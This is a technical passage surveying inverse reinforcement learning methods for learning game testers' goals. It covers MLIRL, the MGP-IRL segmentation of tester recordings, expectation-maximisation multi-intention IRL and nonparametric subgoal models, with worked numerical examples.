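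Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first demonstrated MLIRL on a 5×5 grid with puddles in the middle. They gave it a single expert trajectory that took a shortest path to a goal and avoided every puddle. The three features were ground, puddle and goal. MLIRL gave the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than ground. The expert's exact path had a probability of 0.1662 under these weights.

A likelihood of 0.1662 is high for a complete path. A shortest path on an open board of this size has at most eight moves, and a player choosing randomly among four directions would make a particular sequence of eight moves with a probability of 1 in 65,536. Vroman's thesis reports the same likelihood with the higher β. This is consistent with the formulas, because changing β rescales the best weights but doesn't change the highest possible likelihood.

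The expert might have missed the puddles by luck, since there were many shortest paths. MLIRL still gives puddles a low weight because that makes the recorded path more probable. Similarly, if a tester happens not to touch a fire in one short recording, MLIRL could give touching fires a negative weight, even if the tester planned to check them later.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then compared seven algorithms on a 16-by-16 grid divided into 16 regions. They gave the regions random weights, calculated the best policy and used it to generate trajectories of up to 60 steps. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The algorithms received the trajectories and each square's region, and had to produce a policy that scored well under the hidden weights.

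With 30 or more trajectories, MLIRL scored higher than the other six algorithms, which included maximum entropy IRL and a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggest that maximum entropy IRL did worse because it needs longer trajectories. They averaged the results over only five repetitions.

In Vroman's thesis, MLIRL ties for first place with policy matching on the same kind of grid. Policy matching is an older method that also compares action probabilities, but it minimises the squared differences between the expert's probabilities and its own. Vroman tried several numbers of rounds and kept the one that gave the best results. A studio couldn't choose the number of rounds this way for human testers, because it doesn't know their true weights.

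Ratia and colleagues object that grids with random rewards are too easy, because an algorithm can often do well on them just by finding the most valuable spot. They designed two grids in which the route matters, one with a narrow passage beside a pit and one with paths that the agent shouldn't leave. They also used a sailing task in which the wind keeps changing. Their version of maximum likelihood IRL keeps the ordinary maximum in the Q-value formula and uses the Boltzmann rule only for the action probabilities.

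On both grids, maximum likelihood, policy matching and a third method called MWAL all came close to the expert's score. The sailing task separated them clearly, even though each method had 5,120 trajectories to learn from:

| Method | Score | States where it chose the expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −11.76 | – |
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | 90.9% |
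| MWAL | −15,440 | 83.9% |

Policy matching agreed with the expert almost as often as maximum likelihood did, but its score was far worse. Most of the loss came from a few moves straight into the wind, which this task penalized by 100,000 points each. A tester agent could fail similarly if it copied most of a tester's moves but missed the few that check something important.

Ratia and colleagues also found a way to speed up each round. If a small change in the weights doesn't change the best policy, a program can calculate the gradient much faster. This cut the time for the sailing task from 332 seconds to 53, and the score stayed at −11.76.

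In all these tests, the expert was a program with a linear reward, and the algorithms were given the reward's features. The results therefore show that maximum likelihood IRL works well when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for people.

### Shooter bots and player motives

Researchers have applied IRL to human play in several games. *Learning User Profiles for Automatic Test of Games* (Fernandes, 2021) describes how Tastan and Sukthankar used it in 2011 to build a bot meant to play the shooter Unreal Tournament like a person. The bot had three modes. It explored and gathered resources until it met an enemy, then switched to an attack mode, and from there to a targeting mode to fire. Dividing the game this way makes each learning problem smaller, but the designers choose the modes and decide when the bot switches between them.

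Fernandes also describes a 2018 model by Wang, Sun and Zheng, who studied three years of records from 70,000 World of Warcraft players. They started from a psychological theory of why people play online games, measured a separate reward for each motive and combined the rewards. They found different reward functions for different groups of players. The model didn't need a simulation of the game, which helps with games too large to simulate.

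### Super Mario

In *Learning a Super Mario Controller from Examples of Human Play*, Zambetta, Luo and colleagues (2014) tested whether people would mistake a learned player for a human one. They asked three experienced players to complete a level six times each and chose the one with the best average score as their expert. The expert then played three more levels six times each.

The researchers simplified the game. Mario was always big and couldn't shoot, there were two types of enemy, and the levels had no gaps to jump over. The controller, the program that plays as Mario, saw only a window of five squares by five around him. Zambetta and colleagues defined 20 features, such as moving right, jumping and killing an enemy by stomping on it, and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for ten rounds. The controller's feature totals came very close to the expert's:

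| Feature | Learned weight | Expert's total | Controller's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing by stomping | 0.49 | 9.35 | 9.42 |
| Dealing with a nearby shell | 0.01 | 9.84 | 9.87 |
| Collecting coins | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Moving right | −0.08 | 6.42 | 6.07 |
| Jumping | −0.61 | 1.74 | 1.75 |

Zambetta and colleagues conclude that the expert strongly preferred moving right and cared most about nearby shells. The totals fit that description, but moving right has a slightly negative weight, and the weight for shells is far smaller than the one for stomping. Mario may move right because the enemies are there, so on a level with the enemies to his left, the same weights could make him move left.

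Seventy people then watched video clips of the human expert and the controller and answered an online questionnaire. 25.7% agreed that the controller's play was human-like, and 60% disagreed. For the expert, 65.7% agreed and 20% disagreed. The best controller in a 2012 competition for human-like Mario play had scored 0.08 percentage points higher than this one, but with different clips and judges.

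Some participants knew from the start that a computer had played in some of the clips, and others didn't. Zambetta and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers (p = 0.767), but only 22 people had known. The clips may have mattered more. The groups that rated the controller lower had watched it on a fairly empty level, where it had little to do.

The controller stomped on more enemies than the expert but collected fewer coins and never picked up a flower. Zambetta and colleagues suggest that the expert rarely demonstrated some of these actions, and that coins and flowers were often outside the small window. They also point out that the controller always takes the same action in the same state. If a player runs into a wall ten times and then jumps over it, the controller may learn only to run into the wall. A Boltzmann policy would sometimes jump. A game tester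 could be running into the wall and jumping over it as two separate checks.

### Player profiles for automated testing

Fernandes's own project was closer to game testing. The thesis used 270 recordings from a two-dimensional Zelda-style game, 90 from each of three levels. The levels had the same map but different numbers of enemies and coins. The player had to reach a flower at the end and could fight or avoid the enemies on the way.

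Because people played in different ways, Fernandes grouped the recordings by the player's final distance from the flower, remaining health, coins collected and enemies defeated. This gave five player profiles. A second version adjusted the coin and enemy counts for differences between levels and gave eleven profiles. Fernandes then ran maximum entropy IRL on each profile and calculated a policy from the learned reward.

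Each agent had a navigation mode and a combat mode. The combat mode had only 12 states, which combined the distance to the enemy with the player's remaining health. The navigation mode had 1,285 states, one for each position on a simplified map. Fernandes divided the map into eight areas to speed up learning. Each position was its own feature, so the learned weights applied to particular places on the map, and Fernandes acknowledges that they would be useless on a different layout.

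To measure how well the agents copied the players, Fernandes compared the agent's action with the players' average action at each position the players had visited. Fernandes counted agreement above 50% as a success, with five possible actions to choose from. Using more profiles helped. The agents passed this mark in 12 of 39 combinations of profile and area with five profiles, and in 55 of 84 with eleven.

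Fernandes also tested the agents on a new level with the same map but different numbers and positions of enemies and coins:

| Version | Reached the end | Died | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five profiles | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Eleven profiles | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Some failures resulted from the recordings. All the players in one profile had died before reaching the area with the flower, so the agent had learned nothing about it and couldn't finish. Other agents had learned from the easiest level, which had a single enemy, and Fernandes suggests this may have left them poorly prepared for combat.

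Fernandes also shortened the recordings by keeping at most four copies of any repeated combination of position and action. This reduced computing time and stopped places where players had lingered from getting too much reward. Applying the same limit to a tester's recording could remove real evidence, because a tester who pushes against one wall ten times may be checking whether it eventually gives way.

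In the thesis, Fernandes measured how far the agents got, what they collected, how many enemies they defeated and how much of the map they covered, but not how many bugs they found. Fernandes left it to future work to have the agents test particular parts of a game.

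## Splitting a tester's trajectory into successive goals

A game tester often switches goals during a run, but the recording doesn't mark the switches. Ariyurek and colleagues look for them with multiple greedy-policy inverse reinforcement learning (MGP-IRL), an algorithm that cuts a recording into segments and estimates separate feature weights for each.

### Why one set of weights isn't enough

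Suppose the key, the avatar and the door are in one row. The avatar starts next to the key, facing it, with three floor squares between the avatar and the door. The tester leaves the key, walks to the door and bumps into it on the fourth action. Then the tester walks back and hits the key with the sword on the eighth action. Hitting the key at the start would have taken one action.

To explain this run with one reward function, IRL needs a weight for bumping into the door and a weight for hitting the key. With the study's discount of 0.95, the two possible orders are worth

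door first: 0.95³ w_door + 0.95⁷ w_key

key first: w_key + 0.95⁴ w_door

The tester's order is worth more only if w_door is more than seven times w_key. But a tester who wanted to check the door and then the key may have cared equally about both. The necessary ratio also depends on the layout. If it takes eight actions to bump into the door, w_door must be more than 15 times w_key. An agent with a ratio of 8 would copy the tester's order on the short level and reverse it on the long one.

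Two successive goals avoid this problem. The agent first gets a reward only for the door and then only for the key, so the order stays the same on every level. Ariyurek and colleagues consider the order important because testers choose it for a purpose. They also point out that an agent with one combined goal may skip a check because of a new level's layout. For example, it might open the door and end the level before hitting the key.

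The interaction state already helps a little. Once the tester has bumped into the door, the memory marks the door as tested, so a single reward function can explain why the tester turns back. Without that memory, the tester's moves seem contradictory because they cross the same squares in both directions. If the model's input includes only the avatar's position, and the tester left a square once to the right and once to the left, the model can do no better than give each move a probability of one half.

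Stricter methods can fail completely in this situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) starts from Ng and Russell's original formulation, which accepts a reward function only if every observed action is at least as good as all the alternatives. If an expert goes right from a square at one time and left at another, the two moves must tie for best. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this requirement, because it makes all actions equally good, but it explains nothing. Zhu and colleagues consider it the likely result when an expert pursues conflicting subgoals. MLIRL allows for mistakes, so it doesn't have to return zero, but its reward function is still a compromise between the goals.

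Zhu and colleagues require actions to be optimal only within the segment of the recording that belongs to one subgoal. They tested this on a snake that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid. The reward moves to a random square whenever the snake reaches it. The recording had 2,022 actions, and the reward moved 48 times. The method found the right square for every segment, and its predictions matched 94% of the snake's actions. The whole calculation took less than half a second. However, the researchers told the program when the reward had moved. The experiment therefore shows that finding the goals can be easy once the segment boundaries are known, but a tester's recording doesn't include them.

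*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, by Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, notes that earlier IRL algorithms assumed a single reward function for each trajectory. The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, for example, assigns one intention to each whole trajectory. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes methods that find segments first and then solve the IRL problem for each one, because a single reward function for a complex task may be difficult or even impossible to find. Other methods, such as the one in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* by Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), calculate how likely each goal is at every step instead of dividing the trajectory into fixed segments.

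### How MGP-IRL works

MGP-IRL assumes that each part of a recording is close to optimal for some goal. As Arıyürek describes it, the algorithm first cuts the recording into very small pieces and then tries to join them up again. It takes a game, a recording and a threshold, and works as follows:

1. Replay the recording and cut it wherever the type of contact changes.
2. Turn the next piece into a feature.
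3. Add the piece to the current segment, and its feature to the segment's list of features.
4. Replay the enlarged segment and count how often the tester repeated each contact.
5. Run MLIRL on the enlarged segment to estimate the feature weights.
6. Calculate the log-likelihood of the enlarged segment with those weights.
7. Compare this with the log-likelihood of the segment before the piece was added. If the merge rule allows it, keep the enlarged segment and return to step 2 with the next piece. Otherwise, turn the old segment into a test goal and start a new segment with the same piece.

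When no pieces are left, the last segment becomes a test goal too.

In step 1, two contacts have the same type if they involve the same two kinds of object and the same kind of action, Move or Use. Position and direction don't matter, so ten bumps in a row into ten different walls form one piece. A change in the avatar's condition doesn't start a new piece by itself, but picking up the key does, because it is a new type of contact.

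A single accidental sword stroke can create a new piece of the trajectory, which may become a separate goal. Ariyurek and colleagues leave robustness to random actions for future work.

The feature in step 2 gets its objects, type and avatar condition from the recording. Its weight, direction preference and repetition limit are still blank. Contacts the tester never made don't become features, so MLIRL has fewer weights to estimate and needs less data.

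The repetition limit has to be set before MLIRL can estimate the weights. If a tester hits a wall twice and leaves, MLIRL can't estimate the reward for a hit without knowing whether a third hit would also have earned one. Neither the article nor the thesis gives an exact rule for setting the limit when a tester hits one wall once and another three times.

When the program closes a segment in step 7, it calculates a criterion for each feature with a weight of zero or more. The criterion sets how many objects an agent must test on a new level. The program then moves the game forward to the end of the segment and clears the interaction state. The next segment therefore starts with the board as the tester left it, but without any record of earlier checks.

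This can distort the next set of weights. Suppose a tester hits the left walls in one segment and the right walls in a later one. In the later segment, the left walls count as untested again, so the tester appears to ignore them. This makes hitting walls look less valuable than it was.

### Choosing the direction preference

The program runs steps 2 to 6 twice for each piece, once with the direction preference Each and once with All. It keeps the version with the higher likelihood.

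For example, a tester hits a wall from the left, walks round it and hits it from below. Under All, these are two hits on the same wall, so the repetition limit is 2. Hitting the wall twice from the left would have earned the same reward, so the walk looks like a waste of time. Under Each, the second side has its own reward and the tester has to walk there to get it, so the recording is more probable than under All.

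Now suppose the tester hits each wall from one side and moves on. All fits this behavior better than Each, because under Each the tester leaves rewards behind on the other sides of every wall, while under All none remain. If the other sides are hard to reach, the difference may be small, and the recording then provides little evidence for either preference.

### The merge rule

Let κ_a be the log-likelihood of the segment before the new piece and κ_b the log-likelihood afterwards. The program merges if

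κ_a − κ_b ≤ κ_T

where κ_T is the threshold. The left-hand side is the amount by which the log-likelihood falls, and it is negative if the log-likelihood rises. Ariyurek and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

In their example, a tester hits walls on the way to the door, tries to go through the door and then hits the key. They expect the likelihood to rise when the program adds the door, because the door explains why the tester went that way. They expect it to fall when the program adds the key, because the tester could have hit the key earlier. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from their experiments:

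| Piece added | Old log-likelihood | New log-likelihood | Fall | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | −4.0 | −3.6 | −0.4 | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| Key | −3.6 | −4.3 | 0.7 | Split | Split | Merge |

At thresholds of 0 and 0.5, the run splits into a goal with walls and the door, then a goal with the key. At 1.0, the whole run is one goal.

A fall of 0.7 means the segment's probability has roughly halved, since exp(−0.7) is about 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 allows the probability to drop to 61% of its old value, and a threshold of 1.0 allows a drop to 37%.

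The program also merges in two cases where the likelihood doesn't matter:

- The current segment is empty. This is always true right after a split, so the piece that caused the split becomes the start of the next segment.
- The new piece adds no new feature. If the segment already includes bumping into walls, any further bumps join it automatically.

The automatic merge can greatly change the number of goals. For example, a tester might bump into a wall, hit it with the sword, and do the same at the next 20 walls. Each bump and each hit is a separate piece, which makes 42 pieces. If the program merges the first bump with the first hit, all the other pieces automatically join them in a single goal. If it splits them, nearly the same decision comes up at the next piece, and the program could end up with dozens of goals that each contain a single contact.

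Small falls can also add up. At a threshold of 0.5, a segment's value could fall from −4.0 to −4.4, then −4.8 and then −5.2 as the program adds new types of contact. The program compares each new value only with the previous one, so it merges at each fall of 0.4, even though it would have rejected a single fall of 1.2.

### Longer segments have lower likelihoods

The log-likelihood in MLIRL has one term per action, and no term is above zero. If the weights stay the same, extra actions can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. If a model gives each of the tester's actions a probability of 90%, ten more actions lower the log-likelihood by 1.05, which is enough for a split at all three thresholds even though the model predicts the tester very well.

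The log-likelihood can rise only if the new weights make the earlier actions more probable. To see how much more probable, suppose that the pieces in the table above have 12, 4 and 5 actions:

| Segment | Actions | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per action | Typical probability of an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 12 | −4.0 | −0.333 | 72% |
| Walls and door | 16 | −3.6 | −0.225 | 80% |
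| Walls, door and key | 21 | −4.3 | −0.205 | 81% |

Adding the key lowers the sum by 0.7 but slightly improves the fit per action. If the program uses the sum, it splits at thresholds of 0 and 0.5. If it divides the sum by the number of actions, it merges at all three thresholds.

Neither the article nor the thesis mentions dividing by length. Both refer to the likelihood in MLIRL, which suggests a plain sum. But a plain sum is hard to reconcile with Ariyurek and colleagues' finding that a threshold of 1.0 mostly left the recordings whole.

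With a plain sum, ordinary walking should often cause a split at a threshold of 1.0. When two moves are equally good, the model gives each a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 to the sum. A walk to an object three squares to the right and two squares up involves at least two such choices, which add at least 1.39. Other features might break some of these ties, and new weights might offset some of the increase. The smallest game also has only a few types of contact, so many pieces merge automatically. Still, a recording stays whole only if it passes the test every time a new type of contact appears.

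Dividing by length would explain the result more easily. A player who picks randomly among six actions has a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action, and a perfectly predictable player has a log-likelihood of 0. A fall of 1.0 per action would therefore be very large, and almost every piece would pass. But this is only indirect evidence, and anyone reproducing MGP-IRL would have to check the original code or try both versions, because the thresholds mean very different things in each.

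Another problem is that the rule compares an enlarged segment with a shorter one, so the two likelihoods describe different sets of actions. It would be fairer to compare the enlarged segment with the same actions split into two goals. Suppose the door piece has a log-likelihood of −0.3 by itself, and the key piece −0.5:

| Piece | Separate goals | One goal | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | −4.0 − 0.3 = −4.3 | −3.6 | One goal |
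| Key | −3.6 − 0.5 = −4.1 | −4.3 | Separate goals |

Most of the 0.7 fall for the key then comes from having more actions to explain, and merging it with the other pieces accounts for only 0.2.

This comparison is also imperfect, because short pieces are easy to explain. Almost any short walk that ends at the key looks like a good way to reach it. A program that only maximizes fit may therefore split the trajectory too often, so it needs a penalty for each extra goal.

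### Merges and cuts that the program can't undo

A greedy algorithm makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. The word "greedy" in the name MGP-IRL refers to the policies, but the program also joins pieces greedily. It can't separate pieces it has merged or reopen a segment it has closed.

For example, a tester bumps into several walls, then hits a few others with the sword on the way to the key, and finally hits the key. The hits on the walls belong with the key, because the key explains the route. But the program has to decide whether to merge the bumps and the hits before it has looked at the key. With a threshold of 1.0 and these illustrative values, it makes the wrong choice:

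| Segment | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Bumps | −3.0 |
| Bumps and hits | −3.9 |
| Bumps, hits and key | −5.2 |
| Key | −0.5 |
| Hits and key | −0.6 |

The fall from −3.0 to −3.9 is small enough that the program merges the bumps and the hits. The next fall is 1.3, so the key becomes a separate goal. The total is −4.4, but cutting after the bumps instead would have given −3.6 with the same number of goals.

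Greedy cutting works perfectly under certain conditions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert whose reward function changes over time. Their program starts at the end and works backwards. It extends each interval for as long as a single reward function can explain the expert's behaviour exactly, then starts a new one.

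They proved that this gives the fewest possible changes. The proof relies on the fact that a reward function that explains an interval also explains every part of it. Ending an interval early therefore never helps, because it leaves more for the next interval to cover.

MGP-IRL doesn't have this guarantee, since it tests whether the likelihood falls too far. A segment with walls and the key may fail that test, while a longer one that also includes the door might pass. The program stops at the first failure, so it never tests the longer one.

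The exact method also needs far more data. It requires the probability of every action in every state at each point in time, which a researcher has to estimate from recordings. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a grid of five squares by five with 50 time steps and five changes of reward:

| Trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
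| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, the program has to allow for larger errors in the probabilities, so one reward function can cover a longer interval. As a result, the program misses some changes in the reward function but doesn't detect false ones. MGP-IRL can work with a single recording because it estimates only a few feature weights, while the exact method solves for a separate reward for every state and action.

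Ariyurek and colleagues suggest replacing their greedy approach with dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. They don't describe a specific version, but a simple one would calculate a score for every possible segment and then work through the recording from the start. The best score for the first j pieces would be

best(j) = max over i < j of [best(i) + score(i + 1, j) − penalty]

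Here score(i + 1, j) is the log-likelihood of the segment from piece i + 1 to piece j, and best(0) is 0. The program can calculate each score separately because the recording shows the board at the start of every segment and the interaction state is always empty at that point.

The researchers acknowledge that this takes longer. A recording with 30 pieces has 465 possible segments, so running MLIRL once per segment for each of the two direction preferences takes 930 runs. The greedy version needs between 60 and 118, depending on how often it splits. Many of the additional runs also cover long segments, which take more time.

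*PRIMT* (2025), a paper on training robots, uses a faster search algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) to divide a robot's movements into phases such as reaching and grasping. PELT finds the set of cuts with the lowest total score, which includes a penalty for each cut. A larger penalty leads to fewer segments. *PRIMT* bases the cuts on changes in how the robot moves, so it doesn't have to run IRL for each possible segment. But a tester's avatar moves in much the same way whether it is heading for a wall or a key, so movement alone would reveal little about the tester's goals.

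Dynamic programming would correct bad early merges, but it would still depend on the score. If the score favours short segments, dynamic programming would find even more of them than the greedy version does. Someone would also have to choose the penalty, just as Ariyurek and colleagues had to choose a threshold.

### Letting testers mark their own goals

Ariyurek and colleagues also suggest asking testers to divide up their own recordings. A tester might press a button after finishing with the walls and again after finishing with the door. MGP-IRL would then only have to find the repetition limits, direction preferences and weights, without needing the merge threshold or the greedy search.

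It makes extra work for the testers, and the researchers expect it to be practical only for a studio's own testers. In an open beta test, where the public plays an unfinished game, a studio can collect many recordings but can't easily give the players instructions. The researchers also note that the weights improve with more data, so a tester would have to repeat the same goal in several runs.

Research on robots supports the idea that marking goals reduces the data needed for learning. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, 2018), a person gives complete demonstrations and marks some important states along the way. If the robot performs poorly on one part of the task, it requests another demonstration of that part only. In several route-planning tasks, the system needed only a fraction of the demonstrations that ordinary IRL did.

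Game testers may not get the same benefit. A robot's subgoal is a particular state that a person can point to, such as a place the robot has to pass through. A tester's goal may be to check most of the walls, which many different states would satisfy. Testers may also change their minds halfway through a check or do two checks at once, and a mark at the end of a segment wouldn't show this. Having to name each goal might also make them test more systematically than usual, and then the recordings wouldn't show how they normally work.

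A language model could do some of the marking instead. *GRACE* (2025) gives a language model a recorded trajectory and asks which states, if any, are goal states. The model then writes a Python reward function that should give these states high rewards and all others low ones. This would take no extra effort from players, so a studio could also use it for beta tests.

However, the prompt in *GRACE* tells the model to consider the instruction the agent was following. A tester working without a script has no such instruction. The model would also need the interaction state or a list of contacts, because the board alone doesn't show every check.

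## Statistical models of people who switch goals

MGP-IRL works on one recording at a time and splits it at definite points. Other methods treat the goal behind each recording or action as a hidden variable and estimate it together with the rewards. They can pool many recordings and, when the evidence is unclear, give each possible goal a probability.

### Three meanings of "several goals"

A set of recordings can contain several goals in different ways:

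- Different people have different goals. One tester checks the walls and another checks the door.
- One person has different goals in different runs. A tester checks the walls in the morning and the door in the afternoon.
- One person changes goals within a run. A tester checks some walls, then the door, then the key.

A method that assigns one goal to each complete recording can handle different people and different runs without information about who made each recording. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues took this approach, as did Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

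A method can handle goal changes within a run only if it allows different actions in the same recording to have different goals. Michini and How (*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, 2018), and Sheng and colleagues present methods that can do this. These methods can also handle a person who never switches, but allowing for switches adds unknowns to estimate.

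Ariyurek and colleagues classify testers' recordings as runs with several subgoals. Their 15 participants may also have differed from one another and from run to run, so the recordings could contain all three kinds of variation.

### Sorting complete recordings

If each recording had a label that named its goal, a program could run IRL separately on the recordings with each label. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that the labels are missing and use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique for fitting a model to incomplete data. The user chooses the number of intentions, K. The program gives each intention random feature weights and then alternates between two steps:

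1. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that recording i came from intention j: zᵢⱼ = ρⱼLᵢⱼ / Σₗ ρₗLᵢₗ. Here Lᵢⱼ is the likelihood of the recording under intention j, and ρⱼ is the estimated share of recordings with that intention.
2. In the maximisation step, it sets each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all recordings. It then runs MLIRL once for each intention, and each recording counts in proportion to its zᵢⱼ.

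Suppose there are two recordings, A and B, and two intentions, which start with equal shares. One intention happens to start with a higher weight for walls and the other with a higher weight for the door. These likelihoods are illustrative:

| Round | Recording | Likelihood under "walls" | Likelihood under "door" | Probability of "walls" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.020 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 1 | B | 0.001 | 0.009 | 10% |
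| 2 | A | 0.030 | 0.003 | 89% |
| 2 | B | 0.0005 | 0.012 | 3% |

After the first expectation step, the share of the walls intention becomes (0.8 + 0.1)/2, or 45%. MLIRL then estimates that intention's weights mostly from recording A, which counts eight times as much as B. The new weights fit A better and B worse, so the second round separates the recordings more clearly. A real application needs more recordings than intentions, because otherwise each recording could have its own intention.

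Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on their puddle grid with two simulated experts, one who avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and one who ignored them. The program received 12 trajectories and could represent five intentions. It found two different policies and three duplicates of them, so the extra intentions did no harm. Its assignments were also less certain when the evidence was weak. After one round, it gave an ambiguous path from the expert who ignored puddles a 30% probability of coming from the other expert.

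In a second experiment, one person drove a simulated car on a busy highway in four styles, with a different goal for each. In the safe style, the driver avoided both collisions and the roadside. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The program then watched a short sample of driving in one of these styles and had to drive well by that style's standards. It did better with EM than when it learned from the sample alone or treated all the recordings as the work of one expert.

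The program chooses its actions using the average of all the intentions' reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. This can fail for testers when intentions conflict. If one intention gives 1 point for touching a fire, another takes away 1 point, and both are equally likely, the average reward is 0, so the agent has no reason to check the fire.

A bigger problem is that giving a whole run one label can hide a change of goal. Suppose a tester spends 30 actions on walls and 20 on the door, and each action is 1.5 times as likely under the goal it serves as under the other. The likelihoods multiply, so the whole run is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely under the walls goal as under the door goal. If the two goals have equal shares, EM gives the walls goal a probability of 98%, even though 20 of the 50 actions served the door goal.

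### Grouping similar behaviour first

EM groups trajectories according to which reward function could have produced them. Mone and colleagues instead group them by behaviour before estimating any rewards. They train a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that two slightly altered versions of the same trajectory get similar numbers and different trajectories get different ones. A second program links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly connected groups, without the user having to specify how many there are. They then run IRL separately on each group to estimate its reward function.

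Mone and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots, with three or six expert policies per robot and 100 demonstrations per policy. They scored it from 0 to 1 on how well its groups of demonstrations matched the true policies. It scored 1 on three robots and 0.78 on a walking robot. The main competing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, needs to know the number of groups and requires some labelled examples. It scored 0.45 on the walking robot when given the right number. Simple clustering without the neural network also scored 1 on two of the three robots where the full method did, so the network was most useful where behaviours overlapped.

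On a robot arm that reaches for targets, the method found 12 groups instead of six because it separated elbow-up from elbow-down movements for each target. Mone and colleagues consider this an advantage because a user can choose between the two styles. But the reward function learned from a single group was further from the true one (a distance of 0.71) than Ess-InfoGAIL's (0.62). The distance fell to 0.54 when the researchers combined the two groups for each target.

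Testers could cause the same problem, since two testers with the same goal might move differently. For example, one might check every wall clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Different level layouts would also make the recordings look different. The method still gives each recording only one goal, so it would be more suitable for sorting short segments after another program has split the recordings.

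### An unlimited number of subgoals

Michini and How assign a subgoal label to each action and use a program to estimate the number of subgoals. A subgoal is a single state with a positive reward, and all other states have zero reward. They assume that a person heading for a subgoal follows a Boltzmann policy.

To avoid fixing the number of subgoals, they use the Chinese restaurant process, a probability rule named after customers who choose tables in a restaurant. A new customer is more likely to join a busy table but may start a new one. If c of the first i − 1 actions belong to a subgoal, action i has these probabilities before the program looks at the action itself:

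P(existing subgoal) = c / (i − 1 + η)

P(new subgoal) = η / (i − 1 + η)

The user chooses η, and a higher value makes new subgoals more likely. Suppose η = 1, and seven of the first ten actions belong to the door subgoal and three to the key subgoal. The next action then belongs to the door subgoal with probability 7/11, the key subgoal with probability 3/11, and a new subgoal with probability 1/11.

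The program multiplies each of these values by the probability of the observed action under that subgoal. Suppose the avatar steps right, which has a probability of 0.1 for someone heading to the door, 0.6 for someone heading to the key and 0.2 on average for a new subgoal. After rescaling, the probabilities are 26% for the door, 67% for the key and 7% for a new subgoal.

The program goes through all the actions many times. On each pass, it draws a new label for every action and a new location for every subgoal, making each draw with everything else fixed. This method, called Gibbs sampling, can therefore undo an early mistake, which MGP-IRL can't.

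Michini and How tested their algorithm on a 20-by-20 grid. A simulated expert visited three places in turn, and the algorithm found all three. In another test, the expert visited four places and finished where it had started. The new algorithm found all four, while three older IRL algorithms, which assume a single reward function, never converged on a good answer. When a single reward function had produced the data, the new algorithm performed about as well as the older ones.

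It was also fast after setup. It calculates the Q-values for each possible subgoal only once and considers only states that the expert visited. The setup took 15.3 seconds, and each round afterwards took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 seconds for the older algorithms. With the interaction state, this advantage could disappear, because almost every useful contact would add a possible subgoal with its own set of Q-values.

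### Adding place and time

The Chinese restaurant process ignores when and where an action happened. Šošić and colleagues show that this prevents the model from making useful predictions in new situations. If 60% of the recorded actions were aimed at the door, the model gives a 60% probability that a person is heading for the door, wherever they are standing. The model is also sensitive to noise, because a single wrong step in a long walk can get its own subgoal.

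Their solution is to link each item to another item, with a higher probability for close ones. All items that are connected through such links share a subgoal. They offer two versions:

- The spatial version links states. The distance between two states is the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. Each state has one subgoal, including states that the person never visited.
- The temporal version links actions that happened close together in time. A person can cross the same square twice with different subgoals.

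Testers often cross the same squares with different aims, so the temporal version seems more suitable for them. However, Šošić and colleagues point out that when someone acts differently in the same state, their goal may have changed, or the model's description of the state may leave out something they know. Without the interaction state, the model would wrongly infer a change of goal when a tester acts on the memory of having checked a wall.

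Šošić and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing actions. In the usual Boltzmann policy, a larger reward makes the person seem more careful, even if the task is the same. They rescale the Q-values in each state so that the worst action has a value of 0 and the best has a value of 1:

Q•(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − min Q(s, ·)] / [max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·)]

With these values, the best action is exp(β) times as likely as the worst, whatever the size of the reward. At β = 2, for example, it is about 7.4 times as likely.

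The change also reduces a bias towards subgoals at borders and in corners. On a grid with random movement, an agent that aims for a corner bounces off the walls and keeps landing there. This raises the Q-values for that corner and makes it look like a more probable subgoal than it is. This bias would be especially misleading in game testing, because testers often go to the border on purpose to check its walls.

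To test the temporal version, the researchers guided a robot arm by hand through eight patterns of movement and marked the true subgoals themselves. The temporal version's errors in locating the subgoals were on average more than 70% smaller than those of Michini and How's method. Both methods made larger errors near the switches between subgoals, where the researchers' marks were somewhat subjective.

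### Do the subgoals carry over to another level?

Ariyurek and colleagues object that both methods define subgoals as states, which makes them hard to use on other levels. They add that neither method estimates how often a tester repeats a check or whether the direction matters.

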